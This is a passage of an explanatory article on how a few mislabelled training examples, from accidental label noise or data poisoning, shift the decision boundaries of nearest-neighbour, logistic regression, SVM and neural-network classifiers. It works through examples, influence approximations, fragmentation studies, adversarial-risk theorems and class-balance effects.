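# How a few mislabelled training points can change a classifier's decision zones

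## What are decision zones, margins and fragile regions?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as e-mails into spam and legitimate mail, or medical scans into healthy and diseased. A learning algorithm, not a programmer, derives the sorting rule from training examples. Each example pairs an input with a label, which is the class that a person or process has declared correct. Training sets usually contain some wrong labels, either by accident or because an attacker planted them. Researchers in both statistics and computer security study how much harm a few wrong labels can do, and which inputs they affect.

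### Zones, scores and margins

Take a mail filter that looks at only two numbers: x₁, the count of links in a message, and x₂, the count of words in capitals. Every e-mail is then a point in the plane. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Suppose that training has produced the rule

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12

and that the filter calls a message spam when f(x) is positive. The number f(x) is the score. The decision zone of a class is the set of all inputs to which the classifier gives that class, so the spam zone here is everything above the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12 and the legitimate zone everything below it. The line itself, where the score is zero, is the decision boundary. The two zones fill the whole plane, including parts where no training example ever fell.

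With more than two classes, the classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where the two classes' scores are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). The mail filter fits this definition if we treat its single score as the spam score minus the legitimate score.

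A message with two links and two capitalised words scores 2. One with four links and five capitalised words scores 20. Both land in the spam zone, but the textbook *Machine Learning* (2018) treats the size of the score as a sign of how reliable the classification is, and on that reading the filter is much surer of the longer-winded message. Whether it is *right* depends on the label as well, which is why Meila (2023), in *Training predictors, Part II*, defines the margin of an example as

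y·f(x).

The margin is positive when the score and label have the same sign, and negative when the classifier gets the example wrong. The message that scores 2 has margin 2 if it is spam and −2 if it is a legitimate newsletter.

This score margin has arbitrary units. Multiply every coefficient in the rule by ten and each margin grows tenfold, though the zones have not changed at all. Distance avoids the problem. For a linear rule, the distance from a point to the boundary is

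|f(x)| / ‖w‖

where w is the vector of weights, here (3, 4), and ‖w‖ is its length, here 5. The two messages lie 0.4 and 4 units from the line. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia point out that rescaling the rule leaves this quantity alone. It does still depend on how one measures the inputs (count links by the dozen and all the distances change), so margins of either kind compare best within one model and one dataset.

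### How training places the boundary

The algorithm chooses among possible lines by using a loss function to measure how badly each one fits. The loss function scores the classifier's output on each example, with higher scores for worse outputs. Training then searches for the weights with the lowest average loss over the training set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this procedure by its usual name, empirical risk minimisation.

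The obvious cost is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the zero-one loss. Unfortunately the task of minimising it is NP-hard even for linear rules, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Practitioners therefore use substitutes that vary continuously with the margin. Two matter most here:

- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − y·f(x))
- logistic loss: log(1 + exp(−y·f(x)))

The hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, and below that it rises by one unit for every unit the margin falls. The logistic loss never reaches zero, but it is negligible for large margins.

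| Margin y·f(x) | Zero-one loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | nearly 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2.13 |
| −20 | 1 | 21 | 20.00 |

The bottom row shows the message with four links and five capitalised words after its label was changed from spam to legitimate. Its zero-one loss is the same as for any other mistake, but its hinge loss is seven times that of the mistake in the row above. Neither substitute for the zero-one loss has an upper limit, so a single wrong label can affect the boundary somewhat. This effect is called influence, which is the estimated change in a trained model when someone adds, removes or relabels one training example.

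There is a loophole in the hinge loss. If a line already separates the classes, one can scale up its weights until every margin exceeds 1, and the loss falls to zero without the line moving. Training therefore usually adds a penalty on large weights, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where n is the number of training examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the purpose of such penalties, which go by the name of regularisation, as better performance on new inputs.

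### The models

A **nearest-neighbour** classifier stores the training set and gives a new input the most common class among the k stored examples closest to it. It has no weights and minimises no loss. With k = 1, the whole region closer to one training example than to any other gets that example's label. Some versions count closer neighbours more heavily. Faouzi and Colliot (2023) warn in *Classic machine learning methods* that this makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, because one very close point can outweigh all the other neighbours.

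**Logistic regression** uses a linear score, as in the mail filter, and training minimises the logistic loss. The formula 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 2 becomes an 88 per cent chance of spam. The boundary is where the probability is 50 per cent.

A linear **support vector machine (SVM)** combines a linear score with the hinge loss and the weight penalty above. Its solution depends on only some of the training examples, called support vectors. *Machine Learning* describes these as the few examples closest to the boundary, which is accurate when a straight line separates the classes cleanly. When no line does, every example with a margin below 1 is also a support vector, including misclassified examples far from the boundary.

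An SVM with a radial kernel draws curved boundaries. Its score is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where the sum runs over the support vectors xᵢ, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset b. Each support vector pulls the score towards its own label, strongly nearby and hardly at all far off, and γ controls how fast the pull fades. The boundary is still flat, but in a transformed space with many more dimensions, so |f(x)|/‖w‖ measures distance there and not in the original plane.

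A neural network passes the input through a chain of layers, each of which forms weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear function to them. No short formula gives the distance from an input to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues define this distance as the length of the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class, and an algorithm has to search for that change. They also tested whether a network's decision zones are connected or split into separate pieces. For CaffeNet, a 2012-style image network, they took 1,000 pairs of inputs in each of three set-ups. Both inputs in a pair had the same predicted class, and they looked for a continuous path between the two that stayed inside the zone. They found one for every pair. This suggests that the zones are large and connected, though a search over sampled pairs could miss small separate regions, and later networks may differ.

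### Where wrong labels come from

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, lists human error, ambiguous cases, faulty annotation pipelines and failing sensors as causes of wrong labels. User feedback can also introduce them. For example, a mail provider that trains on its "report spam" button will collect reports from people who have merely lost interest in a newsletter. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, name open datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors as ways for attackers to tamper with training data, and they consider it impractical to inspect every item in datasets as large as deep learning needs.

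Label noise means wrong labels that arise by accident. In its simplest form each label flips independently with some fixed probability η, below one half. With 1,000 training messages and η = 0.05, about 50 labels come out wrong, scattered wherever chance puts them. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. Diochnos draws the line at two points: a poisoner works within a budget fixed beforehand, and a poisoner chooses which examples to spend it on. So the same 50 wrong labels could all sit in one corner of the plane. (The noise category in Diochnos's chapter is a little wider than plain accident. It also covers a model in which chance picks the examples and an adversary then picks their labels.)

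The poisoning budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker alters or adds. A label flip changes the label of an existing training example, so the size of the training set stays the same. An injection adds a new example, here one with a wrong label, so fifty injections increase a set of 1,000 to 1,050. Flipping requires access to the stored labels, but injecting may require only the ability to send an e-mail and press a button. Both change the class balance, which is the relative number of training examples with each label, unless the attacker offsets the change. Zhao and colleagues describe another family, clean-label attacks, which alter the inputs and leave the labels correct.

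Attackers also differ in their goals. In indiscriminate poisoning, which Zhao and colleagues call untargeted, the attacker tries to raise the overall error. A rival might do this to make customers give up on the filter. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to change the prediction for chosen inputs, for instance to get one particular advertisement into people's inboxes. The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on a set of test examples, which reveals indiscriminate poisoning well but targeted poisoning poorly. If one of 10,000 test messages changes class, accuracy moves by a hundredth of a percentage point.

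### Three senses of "fragile"

A fragile region is a part of the input space where a small change in the training labels changes the predicted class. Testing for this directly means retraining the model for each label change of interest, which soon takes a lot of computation, so in practice people rely on indirect signs. They tend to use the word "fragile" for three different signs.

The most familiar cause of fragility is a low margin, which means the input sits close to the decision boundary. A small shift in the boundary can then change the input's predicted class.

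A region can also be fragile because there are few training examples nearby. The boundary's position then depends on only a few labels, so each one may affect it a lot.

The last is a prediction that changes between training runs. Neural-network training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) uses the established term "churn" for disagreement between two such models on the same test input, and notes that models with equal accuracy can have different boundaries. For a single input, this disagreement can be measured as the probability that two randomly chosen runs give different predictions. If a share p of runs classify the input as spam, that probability is 2p(1 − p), which is zero when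 all runs agree and one half when they split evenly. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) averages the same probability over all inputs to measure how much the whole boundary varies.

Churn can affect easy inputs as well as hard ones. In experiments on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found disagreement between runs even on correctly classified images, and more of it on misclassified ones. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports "ambiguity" of up to about 50 per cent among models of similar accuracy. Ambiguity usually means the share of inputs on which at least one model in the group disagrees with a reference model, so it tends to be higher than the disagreement between a typical pair of models. Variation can also come from the training data.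 *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) examines how individual predictions change when the training sample is redrawn from the same population, and treats these changes as a separate source of inconsistency.

The three signs often appear together, since a boundary that shifts slightly will mostly reclassify the inputs next to it, and it can shift further where data are scarce. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with five random seeds for each type of training. An image's measured distance to the boundary varied less between seeds than the distances of different images varied within one seed. On that easy task, at least, closeness to the boundary depends to a fair degree on the image, not just the training run.

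The mail filter shows how the signs can come apart:

- *Low margin only.* Thousands of training messages crowd both sides of the line, and a new message with three links and one capitalised word scores 1, which puts it 0.2 units from the line. It has plenty of neighbours. If the filter uses logistic regression with a weight penalty, there is a single best line for the data, so every full run of training ends in the same place.
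- *Few neighbours only.* A message arrives with 40 links and 50 capitalised words. It scores 308 and lies 61.6 units from the line, run after run, yet nobody has ever labelled anything like it. The linear filter is extrapolating. A nearest-neighbour filter with k = 1 would take its answer from one distant training example, and flipping that example's label would reverse the answer.
- *Unstable predictions only.* A hundred subscribers receive the same newsletter; 50 report it as spam and 50 keep it. The training set now holds one point a hundred times over, with split labels. A nearest-neighbour filter with k = 1 that breaks ties by one coin toss per run will call the newsletter spam in half its runs. There is no lack of data, and the boundary can be far away, because whichever label wins the toss takes the whole surrounding patch.

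## How does one wrong label move a boundary?

Suppose six training examples lie on a line, with class − at −3, −2 and −1 and class + at 1, 2 and 3. The true border between the classes is at 0, so any − label to the right of 0 is wrong. A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 changes class halfway between −1 and 1, which puts its boundary at 0. A hard-margin SVM, the form used for data that separate cleanly, has the same boundary, because it places the boundary as far as possible from the closest example on either side.

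If we add a training point at 0.4 that is wrongly labelled −, the innermost examples of the two classes are now at 0.4 and 1, and both rules move the boundary to the midpoint, 0.7. Every input between 0 and 0.7 is now in the wrong zone, including those well to the right of the mislabelled point.

If the wrong − sits at 2.5 instead, the two rules no longer give the same result. Nearest neighbour leaves the boundary at 0 and adds a separate region of class − from 2.25 to 2.75. The hard-margin rule has no solution, because no single cut puts every − on one side and every + on the other.

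Each end of the island is halfway between the wrong example and the nearest clean example on that side, so the island covers half the gap between the two clean examples, wherever in the gap the wrong example falls. Denser data therefore make the island smaller. With a + at every tenth of a unit, a wrong − between two of them gets an island only 0.05 wide. Density also helps near the main boundary. If there were clean examples at every tenth of a unit on both sides of 0, a wrong − in place of the + at 0.4 would get an island from 0.35 to 0.45, and the main boundary would stay at 0. The boundary could jump to 0.7 earlier only because there were no clean examples between 0 and 1.

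Voting among more neighbours helps with the island more than with the border. With k = 3, the two clean neighbours of the − at 2.5 outvote it, and the island disappears. The − at 0.4 still moves the boundary to 0.5 because correctly labelled − examples near the border are close enough to vote with it.

### The pull on a logistic boundary

Logistic regression has one slope and one offset for the whole line, so it can't make a separate island around a mislabelled point. A wrong label anywhere in the data changes the weights that set the entire boundary. A short calculation gives the size of the change.

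Write the score as f(x) = w·x, with a constant 1 attached to each input so that the last weight serves as the offset. Training minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ·f(xᵢ))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

which is the logistic loss plus the usual penalty on large weights. (It is a sum over examples here and not an average, which only changes the scale of λ.) Let σ(z) stand for 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The gradient of one example's loss, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, is

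−σ(−y·f(x))·y·x

At the trained weights, all these gradients and the penalty's gradient add up to zero. A new example (x, y) adds one more term, and the weights have to move by some Δw to restore the balance. For a small move, the old gradients change by roughly H·Δw, where

H = Σ p(1 − p)xxᵀ + λI

is the curvature of the training objective, p is the predicted probability of class + for each existing example, and I is the identity matrix. Setting the new total to zero gives

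Δw ≈ H⁻¹·σ(−y·f(x))·y·x

This formula gives the new example's influence, as defined in the previous section, without retraining. The factor σ(−y·f(x)) is the strength of the example's pull on the weights, the vector x sets the pull's direction and also affects its size, and H measures how firmly the existing data hold the weights in place.

| Size of score | Pull if the label is wrong | Pull if the label is right | Curvature p(1 − p) |
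|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A wrong label's pull rises from 0.5 on the boundary towards 1 deep inside the zone, while a clean example's pull shrinks to almost nothing as its score grows. Wrong labels near a busy border have less effect because the examples there add more to H (last column), which makes the border harder to move. For the same x, a clean example on the boundary adds about 14 times as much to H as one with a score of 4. A border with few examples near it is therefore easy to move, but the wrong label that moves it can be elsewhere.

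Flipping a label removes the clean example's pull and adds a wrong example's pull in the opposite direction, so both changes push the weights the same way. The second and third columns of the table always add up to 1, so to this approximation the effect of a flip depends on where the example is and on H, but not on the example's margin. This gives some reason to doubt that flips near the boundary must do the most damage, and a later section tests that claim against experiments.

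The six points give a numerical check. With λ = 1.3, training yields almost exactly f(x) = x, so each example's score is just its position. For the offset, which slides the boundary along the line, the clean examples at ±1 contribute 0.39 to H, those at ±2 contribute 0.21 and those at ±3 only 0.09. The penalty adds 1.3, a large share because the dataset is tiny. The ordering differs for the slope, because its contributions are multiplied by x², which gives distant examples more weight. At higher scores, the fall in p(1 − p) outweighs this effect. Adding twenty clean examples very close to 0, ten from each class, would raise the offset's curvature from about 2 to about 7 and cut the predicted change in the offset to less than a third of its current size.

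With the original six points, a wrong − at 0.4 has a pull of 0.60, and the formula predicts a boundary at 0.32, close to the 0.28 that retraining gives. A wrong − at 2.5 has a pull of 0.92, and the formula predicts a boundary at 1.50, but retraining puts it at 0.55. So the distant wrong label moves the boundary about twice as far as the near one, though much less than the formula predicts.

The error comes from holding H fixed. The wrong example at 2.5 lowers the slope from 1 to 0.58. As the slope falls, the clean examples' scores shrink towards zero and their values of p(1 − p) rise. This roughly doubles the slope's entry in H, making the slope harder to move than it was at the start. One wrong example among thousands usually changes H very little, so the formula is much more accurate. It becomes less accurate again when many labels are wrong, because adding up their separate effects ignores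 how each one changes H for the others.

The formula can also fail in two more basic ways. If the classes separate cleanly and there is no penalty, the logistic loss has no minimum. The weights can grow without limit, every p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero, and dividing by H no longer gives a useful result. In neural networks, the training objective has many low points, and the formula describes a small step from one of them, but a retrained network may end up at another.

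### What the SVM's limit does

The soft-margin SVM allows some examples to be on the wrong side of the boundary. In its common form it minimises

½‖w‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ))

which is the penalised hinge loss from the previous section on a different scale, with C = 1/(nλ). The solution is a weighted sum of training examples, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and every weight αᵢ lies between 0 and C. The upper limit exists because the hinge loss never rises by more than one unit per unit of margin. An example with a margin of −20 is a far worse mistake than one with a margin of 0.5, yet both have exactly the weight C.

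On the line, the hard-margin solution with a wrong − at 0.4 gives that example a weight of 5.6. C = 10 allows this weight, so the boundary moves to 0.7 as before. C = 1 caps the weight at 1, which puts the boundary at 0.5. The wrong − at 2.5, for which the hard-margin rule had no solution, also puts the boundary at 0.5 under either value of C.

| Rule | Boundary with a wrong − at 0.4 | Boundary with a wrong − at 2.5 |
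|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 0.7 | 0, plus an island from 2.25 to 2.75 |
| Nearest neighbour, k = 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hard margin | 0.7 | no solution |
| Linear SVM, C = 10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Linear SVM, C = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logistic regression, λ = 1.3 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

In a linear SVM, C caps a mislabelled example's weight α but not its effect on the weight vector w. The example contributes αyx to w, so it can still shift w a long way if its coordinates are very large. A small C doesn't fully solve this, because it also caps the weights of clean examples.

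A radial kernel removes most of the long-range effect. Each example's contribution to the score fades quickly with distance, as in the previous section's formula, and can't exceed C anywhere. With γ = 1, the − at 2.5 contributes 78 per cent of its weight at x = 2 and 0.2 per cent at x = 0. Whether it creates an island depends on its neighbours. Clean examples with margins above 1 have no weight, but the wrong label lowers nearby scores. Clean examples whose margins fall below 1 as a result become support vectors and counteract it, each with a weight of up to C. In a dense area, a few of them can cancel one wrong label. A lone wrong label creates an island when C and γ are large. A slight long-range effect remains through the offset b, which all inputs share.

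### Islands and fragments in neural networks

A large neural network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolation. A network that does this must misclassify at least a small patch around each mislabelled example, as the nearest-neighbour classifier did at 2.5. But the network has no fixed kernel to keep the effect local, so the rest of the zone may also break up.

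In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues found a way to count the pieces that decision zones break into. An image is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, too many to draw, so they looked at flat slices. They picked three training images, took the plane through them, and classified a grid of points on it. Then they counted the connected patches of a single class. The fragmentation score is the average count over 1,000 triplets. The choice of plane matters a great deal. When they shuffled the images' pixels first, the planes through the shuffled images were nearly uniform, so there was little to count.

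The researchers trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, varying the width (the number of filters in each layer) from 1 unit to the normal 64. They trained one set of networks on clean labels. For the other set, they replaced 20 per cent of the training labels with random wrong ones and used the same wrong labels in every run.

With the noisy labels, test error first fell as the networks got wider, then rose to a peak at width 10, then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network is just able to fit its training set. At width 4, the networks had not fitted most of the wrong labels. At width 10, they had fitted most of the clean examples and some of the wrong ones, and the fragmentation score rose sharply. In the slices, mislabelled images lay right next to a boundary, barely inside their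 wrong class, and the surrounding zones were fragmented. At width 64, the fragments were gone, and the mislabelled images were still assigned their wrong class but lay in the middle of smooth patches. Networks with clean labels had a much smaller peak in fragmentation, at around width 7.

Somepalli and colleagues think the damage at width 10 is more likely to come from extra patches that the network doesn't need than from the patches it needs to fit the wrong labels. Wide networks fit nearly all the wrong labels with far fewer patches, so most of the patches at width 10 can't be necessary. They also measured the average distance from each image to the edge of its patch in ten random directions. For mislabelled images, this distance grew as networks got wider than 10, while test error fell. If the necessary patches were the main source of error, test error should have risen as they grew.

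This argument seems right for the peak in error, with some reservations about the measurement. A slice through one connected zone can show several separate pieces, as a slice through the fingers of a hand would, so the fragmentation score does not count separate zones in the full space. These results are therefore compatible with the finding by Fawzi and colleagues, in the previous section, that zones in CaffeNet were connected. A plane also covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions in a CIFAR-10 image. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* searched for the boundary in up to 50 perpendicular directions around each test image and found that it was only a little farther away in the later directions than in the nearest one. A plane through three photographs could easily miss much of this nearby boundary, and random directions tend to overstate the distance to the closest edge.

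Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024), using a smaller network of four convolutional layers and random wrong labels on 10 per cent of CIFAR-10. They used three random seeds for each width and 500 triplets of images, with each triplet from a single class. Fragmentation peaked again in about the same place as test error, and the peak was higher with the wrong labels than without them. Fragmentation also rose and fell with the error on validation images during training.

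Mouton and colleagues then applied the same count inside the network. Each layer turns an image into a new list of numbers, its hidden representation, and three such representations define a plane just as three images do. The team passed points on this plane through the remaining layers and counted the patches. Hidden layers showed the same peak at the threshold, but the count fell with depth and was lowest at the last convolutional layer. Since points that start deeper pass through fewer layers, this suggests that many layers each add some of the breaks. Large weights are an obvious possible cause, so the team checked them. The overall size of the weights changed smoothly with width, even at the peak. Average weights in the first two layers did rise there, but for clean and noisy labels alike, and the cause remains unknown.

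A few large patches of a foreign class seem to matter more than many small ones, so counting patches may not be the best summary. On a public benchmark of trained image networks, Mouton and colleagues tried to predict which networks would have the largest gap between training and test performance. The patch count scored 17 on the benchmark's test tasks. The share of each plane assigned to a class that none of the three images belonged to scored 26, close to the best existing method's 27.

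### Do the boundaries settle down?

Fragmentation and churn go together. Somepalli and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights and recorded the share of points in the slices where the two gave the same class. Agreement was high for narrow and wide networks and dropped sharply near the threshold, more so with noisy labels. Even standard ResNet-18 networks with clean labels agreed on only about 84 per cent of the points, so some disagreement is normal. (The slices include many points between photographs that look like nothing in particular. Agreement on real images would be higher.)

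Training time produces a similar hump. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* trained networks for 500 passes through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20 per cent of the labels wrong, again using the same wrong labels in each run. Disagreement between runs rose and then fell as training continued, in step with the test error. The paper's explanation is that fitting the noisy examples disturbs the boundary at first, and further training gradually confines the disturbance. The curves are consistent with this explanation but don't isolate the effect of any one wrong label.

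Disagreement is bad news for accuracy whatever its cause. When two runs disagree on a two-class problem, one of them must be wrong. The same paper proves that if the disagreement between runs is V, and the average error is no more than one half, that error is at least

(1 − √(1 − 2V))/2

so runs that disagree on 18 per cent of inputs have an average error of at least 10 per cent.

In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a network wrong labels affect. They took an image, found its nearest neighbour in one network's hidden representation, and checked how close that neighbour was in another network's. In very wide networks the neighbours mostly matched, even when one network had trained on clean labels and the other on moderately noisy ones. The wrong labels did affect the scores just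 before the final class probabilities, where networks trained separately on the same noisy labels still differed. The networks were small and trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The matching neighbours are compatible with the hidden-layer fragmentation, because Umar and colleagues compared where images lie relative to each other, while the patch counts depend on how the later layers divide the space between them.

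*APEX* (2026) tests stability by adding random noise to a network's internal activations. Its "escape noise" is the smallest amount of noise at which the network's original prediction comes up no more than half the time. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, average escape noise fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The experiment found no consistent relation when it added noise to the input images or the weights instead. Looking for fragile regions by adding random noise to the pixels could therefore miss the effect of wrong labels completely.

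The threshold results may not apply to other training setups. The 2022 networks trained for 4,000 passes with a small constant learning rate, and the wrong labels were added partly to make the peak easy to see. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and that stopping training early can remove it. The peak is also not specific to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces it with a linear model and traces the idea back about three decades before its 2019 revival. It also notes that beyond the threshold, larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible, and so simpler in effect. That would explain why the wide networks had smoother zones. Width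 also changes how well a model serves small subgroups, which a later section covers.

### Small islands, large exposure

The islands can do harm even when the zones are smooth and test error is low, because an attacker who can alter an input slightly may be able to push it into one. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. The adversarial risk is the probability that a random input lies within a distance ρ of a point that the classifier assigns to a class other than the input's true one.

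A network's decision boundary can move closer to the training images even without label noise. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) estimated the distance from images to the nearest boundary throughout training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance rose sharply in the first pass through the data and then declined, even while test error was still improving. The question is therefore how much wrong labels add to this decline.

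Go back to the line, and take 1,000 training examples spaced evenly over a length of 10. Flip each label with probability 0.05. Nearest neighbour with k = 1 now has about 50 islands, most of them 0.01 wide, which together cover 5 per cent of the line. With 10,000 examples it has about 500 islands of width 0.001, and they still cover 5 per cent. The extra data have shrunk every island and left the test error where it was. But now let an attacker move each input by up to 0.1. In the first case about 64 per cent of inputs have a wrong label within reach. In the second case practically all of them do. (This ignores the ends of the line and the area right around the true border.)

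That count does not depend on how wide the islands are. Any classifier that fits all the labels is wrong at the mislabelled points, and those errors are enough to establish the count.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, turn this into a theorem. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all the places where inputs can occur, and let η be the noise rate. If the number m of training examples satisfies

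m ≥ (8N/η)·log(2N/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the whole training set has an adversarial risk of at least one quarter. The proof follows the same lines as the example. Enough of the balls contain a fair share of the data, and with enough examples each of those balls will probably catch a mislabelled one. Two points in the same ball are never more than ρ apart, so all the correctly labelled inputs in it are within reach of the error. An earlier theorem, from 2021, needed dense balls of data that each contained a single class. The new one drops both assumptions.

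The formula requires a very large m. On the line above, with ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 133,000 examples, though the direct count shows serious exposure with 1,000. In high dimensions the required m becomes absurdly large, because N grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal's rough calculation for MNIST gives 10⁷⁸⁴ images, yet experiments show a strong effect with the 50,000 that people use.

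The paper also shows that a better proof is impossible without further assumptions. For data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, it constructs a classifier that fits an exponentially large number of mislabelled examples and has almost no adversarial risk. Random points on such a sphere are far from each other, so small perturbations move almost no other points into the tiny islands around the mislabelled ones.

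Real networks must therefore fit wrong labels in a more harmful way than by making tiny islands. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that this comes from networks' inductive bias, the kinds of boundary they tend to learn. They illustrate it with data that lie along a line in a plane. A classifier can fit a wrong label with a tiny island on the line, or with a T-shaped region whose narrow stem touches the line at the mislabelled example and whose wide top runs just above the line. Test error looks the same in both cases because all test inputs lie on the line, but with the T-shaped region, a small nudge upwards puts many clean inputs in the wrong zone. They present this as an illustration of what might happen in networks, and the corresponding claim for simple networks is a conjecture in their paper.

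A poisoner chooses where to put ηm wrong labels among m examples, whereas accidental noise flips labels at random at the same rate η. With a training set larger by roughly a factor of log m, and inputs that can be perturbed by twice the distance ρ, random flipping causes at least half the poisoner's adversarial risk, so the poisoner's advantage is surprisingly small. This result covers only adversarial risk, for a classifier that fits every training label. The placement of wrong labels can still matter a lot for ordinary test error or for one chosen target.

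Human labelling errors harm robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks on human-labelled versions of CIFAR-10, with about 9 per cent of labels wrong, and CIFAR-100, with about 40 per cent wrong. They compared these with networks trained on the same rates of random errors. The random errors caused more adversarial risk on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the network with human errors was nearly as robust as the one with clean labels. This is probably because people mislabel odd images. The mislabelled images scored higher on a measure of how unusual each training image is, and the island of wrong predictions around an odd image has few ordinary images near it. Experiments with random label noise may therefore overstate the harm that ordinary annotation errors do to robustness.

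*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) extends the point to predicting numbers instead of classes. It proves that no method that fits noisy training data too closely can reach the best possible adversarial robustness, though a looser fit can. The paper also describes a "curse of sample size", in which more data make the close-fitting methods less robust. The line with 10,000 examples showed the same effect for classes, as each island was a tenth as wide as before but almost every input was within reach of one.

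## Why must class balance be controlled in these tests?

Suppose an experimenter adds 20 examples near a classifier's boundary, wrongly labels them −, retrains the classifier, and finds that the boundary has moved. The training set now has 20 more − labels, and most learning algorithms favour the more common label, so the boundary would have moved wherever the 20 examples went. It could have moved even if their labels had been right. Until the experimenter separates the effects of location, wrong labels and class balance, the result is weak evidence of where wrong labels do most harm.

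### The effect of class frequency alone

Suppose each class's values of a single input x follow a bell curve (Gaussian) with variance 1, centred at 1 for class + and −1 for class −. The two curves are equally high at x = 0, so the best boundary is there if the classes are equally common. If − examples outnumber + examples, an input at 0 is more likely to be −, and the best boundary moves right to where the + curve is high enough relative to the − curve to offset the smaller number of + examples.

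Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give the general rule for Gaussian classes with the same spread. In this example it puts the boundary at

x = ½·log(n₋/n₊)

where n₋ and n₊ are the numbers of training examples with each label and the logarithm is the natural one. Start from 100 examples per class. Injecting 20 − labels makes the ratio 120 to 100 and moves the boundary to 0.09. Flipping 20 + labels to − makes it 120 to 80 and moves the boundary to 0.20, over twice as far, because each flip adds to one class and takes from the other.

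The table shows the consequences for new inputs, half from each class. Recall is the share of a class's test examples that the classifier gets right, and balanced accuracy is the average recall across classes.

| Training labels, − to + | Boundary | Inputs that change class | Recall of + | Recall of − | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 100 | 0 | none | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
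| 120 to 100 | 0.09 | 2.2% | 81.8% | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| 120 to 80 | 0.20 | 4.9% | 78.7% | 88.5% | 83.6% |

With 20 flipped labels, recall on class + falls by more than five points, but balanced accuracy falls by only half a point because recall on class − rises by nearly as much. An experimenter who looked only at balanced accuracy would miss nearly all of the change.

This calculation changes only the class frequencies, but real wrong labels also change the shapes of the classes. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classifier that estimates each class's average and a shared spread and then applies the rule above, shows the difference. LDA puts the boundary at about 0.23 if all 20 injected − labels sit at 0.4, and at about 0.53 if they sit at 2.5. Twenty extra *correct* − examples, drawn from the − bell curve, would have moved it to 0.09. Location therefore matters a lot here, but a test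 that didn't compare against extra correct examples would overstate the effect of the wrong labels in both places.

### Random flips and uneven classes

One might hope to avoid the problem by flipping labels at random, at the same rate in each class. For some classifiers this works. Let η(x) be the true probability of class + at x, and let ρ be the flip rate. Cannings and colleagues' formula for the probability of a + *label* at x then simplifies to

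½ + (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − ½)

With ρ = 0.3, where 80 per cent of examples are truly +, 62 per cent are labelled +. The majority is smaller but still correct, and this holds everywhere as long as ρ is below one half. A classifier that follows the local majority closely enough therefore learns the right boundary, given enough data. Cannings and colleagues prove this for nearest-neighbour voting, if k grows with the dataset but more slowly, and for an SVM with a radial kernel on inputs within a bounded region.

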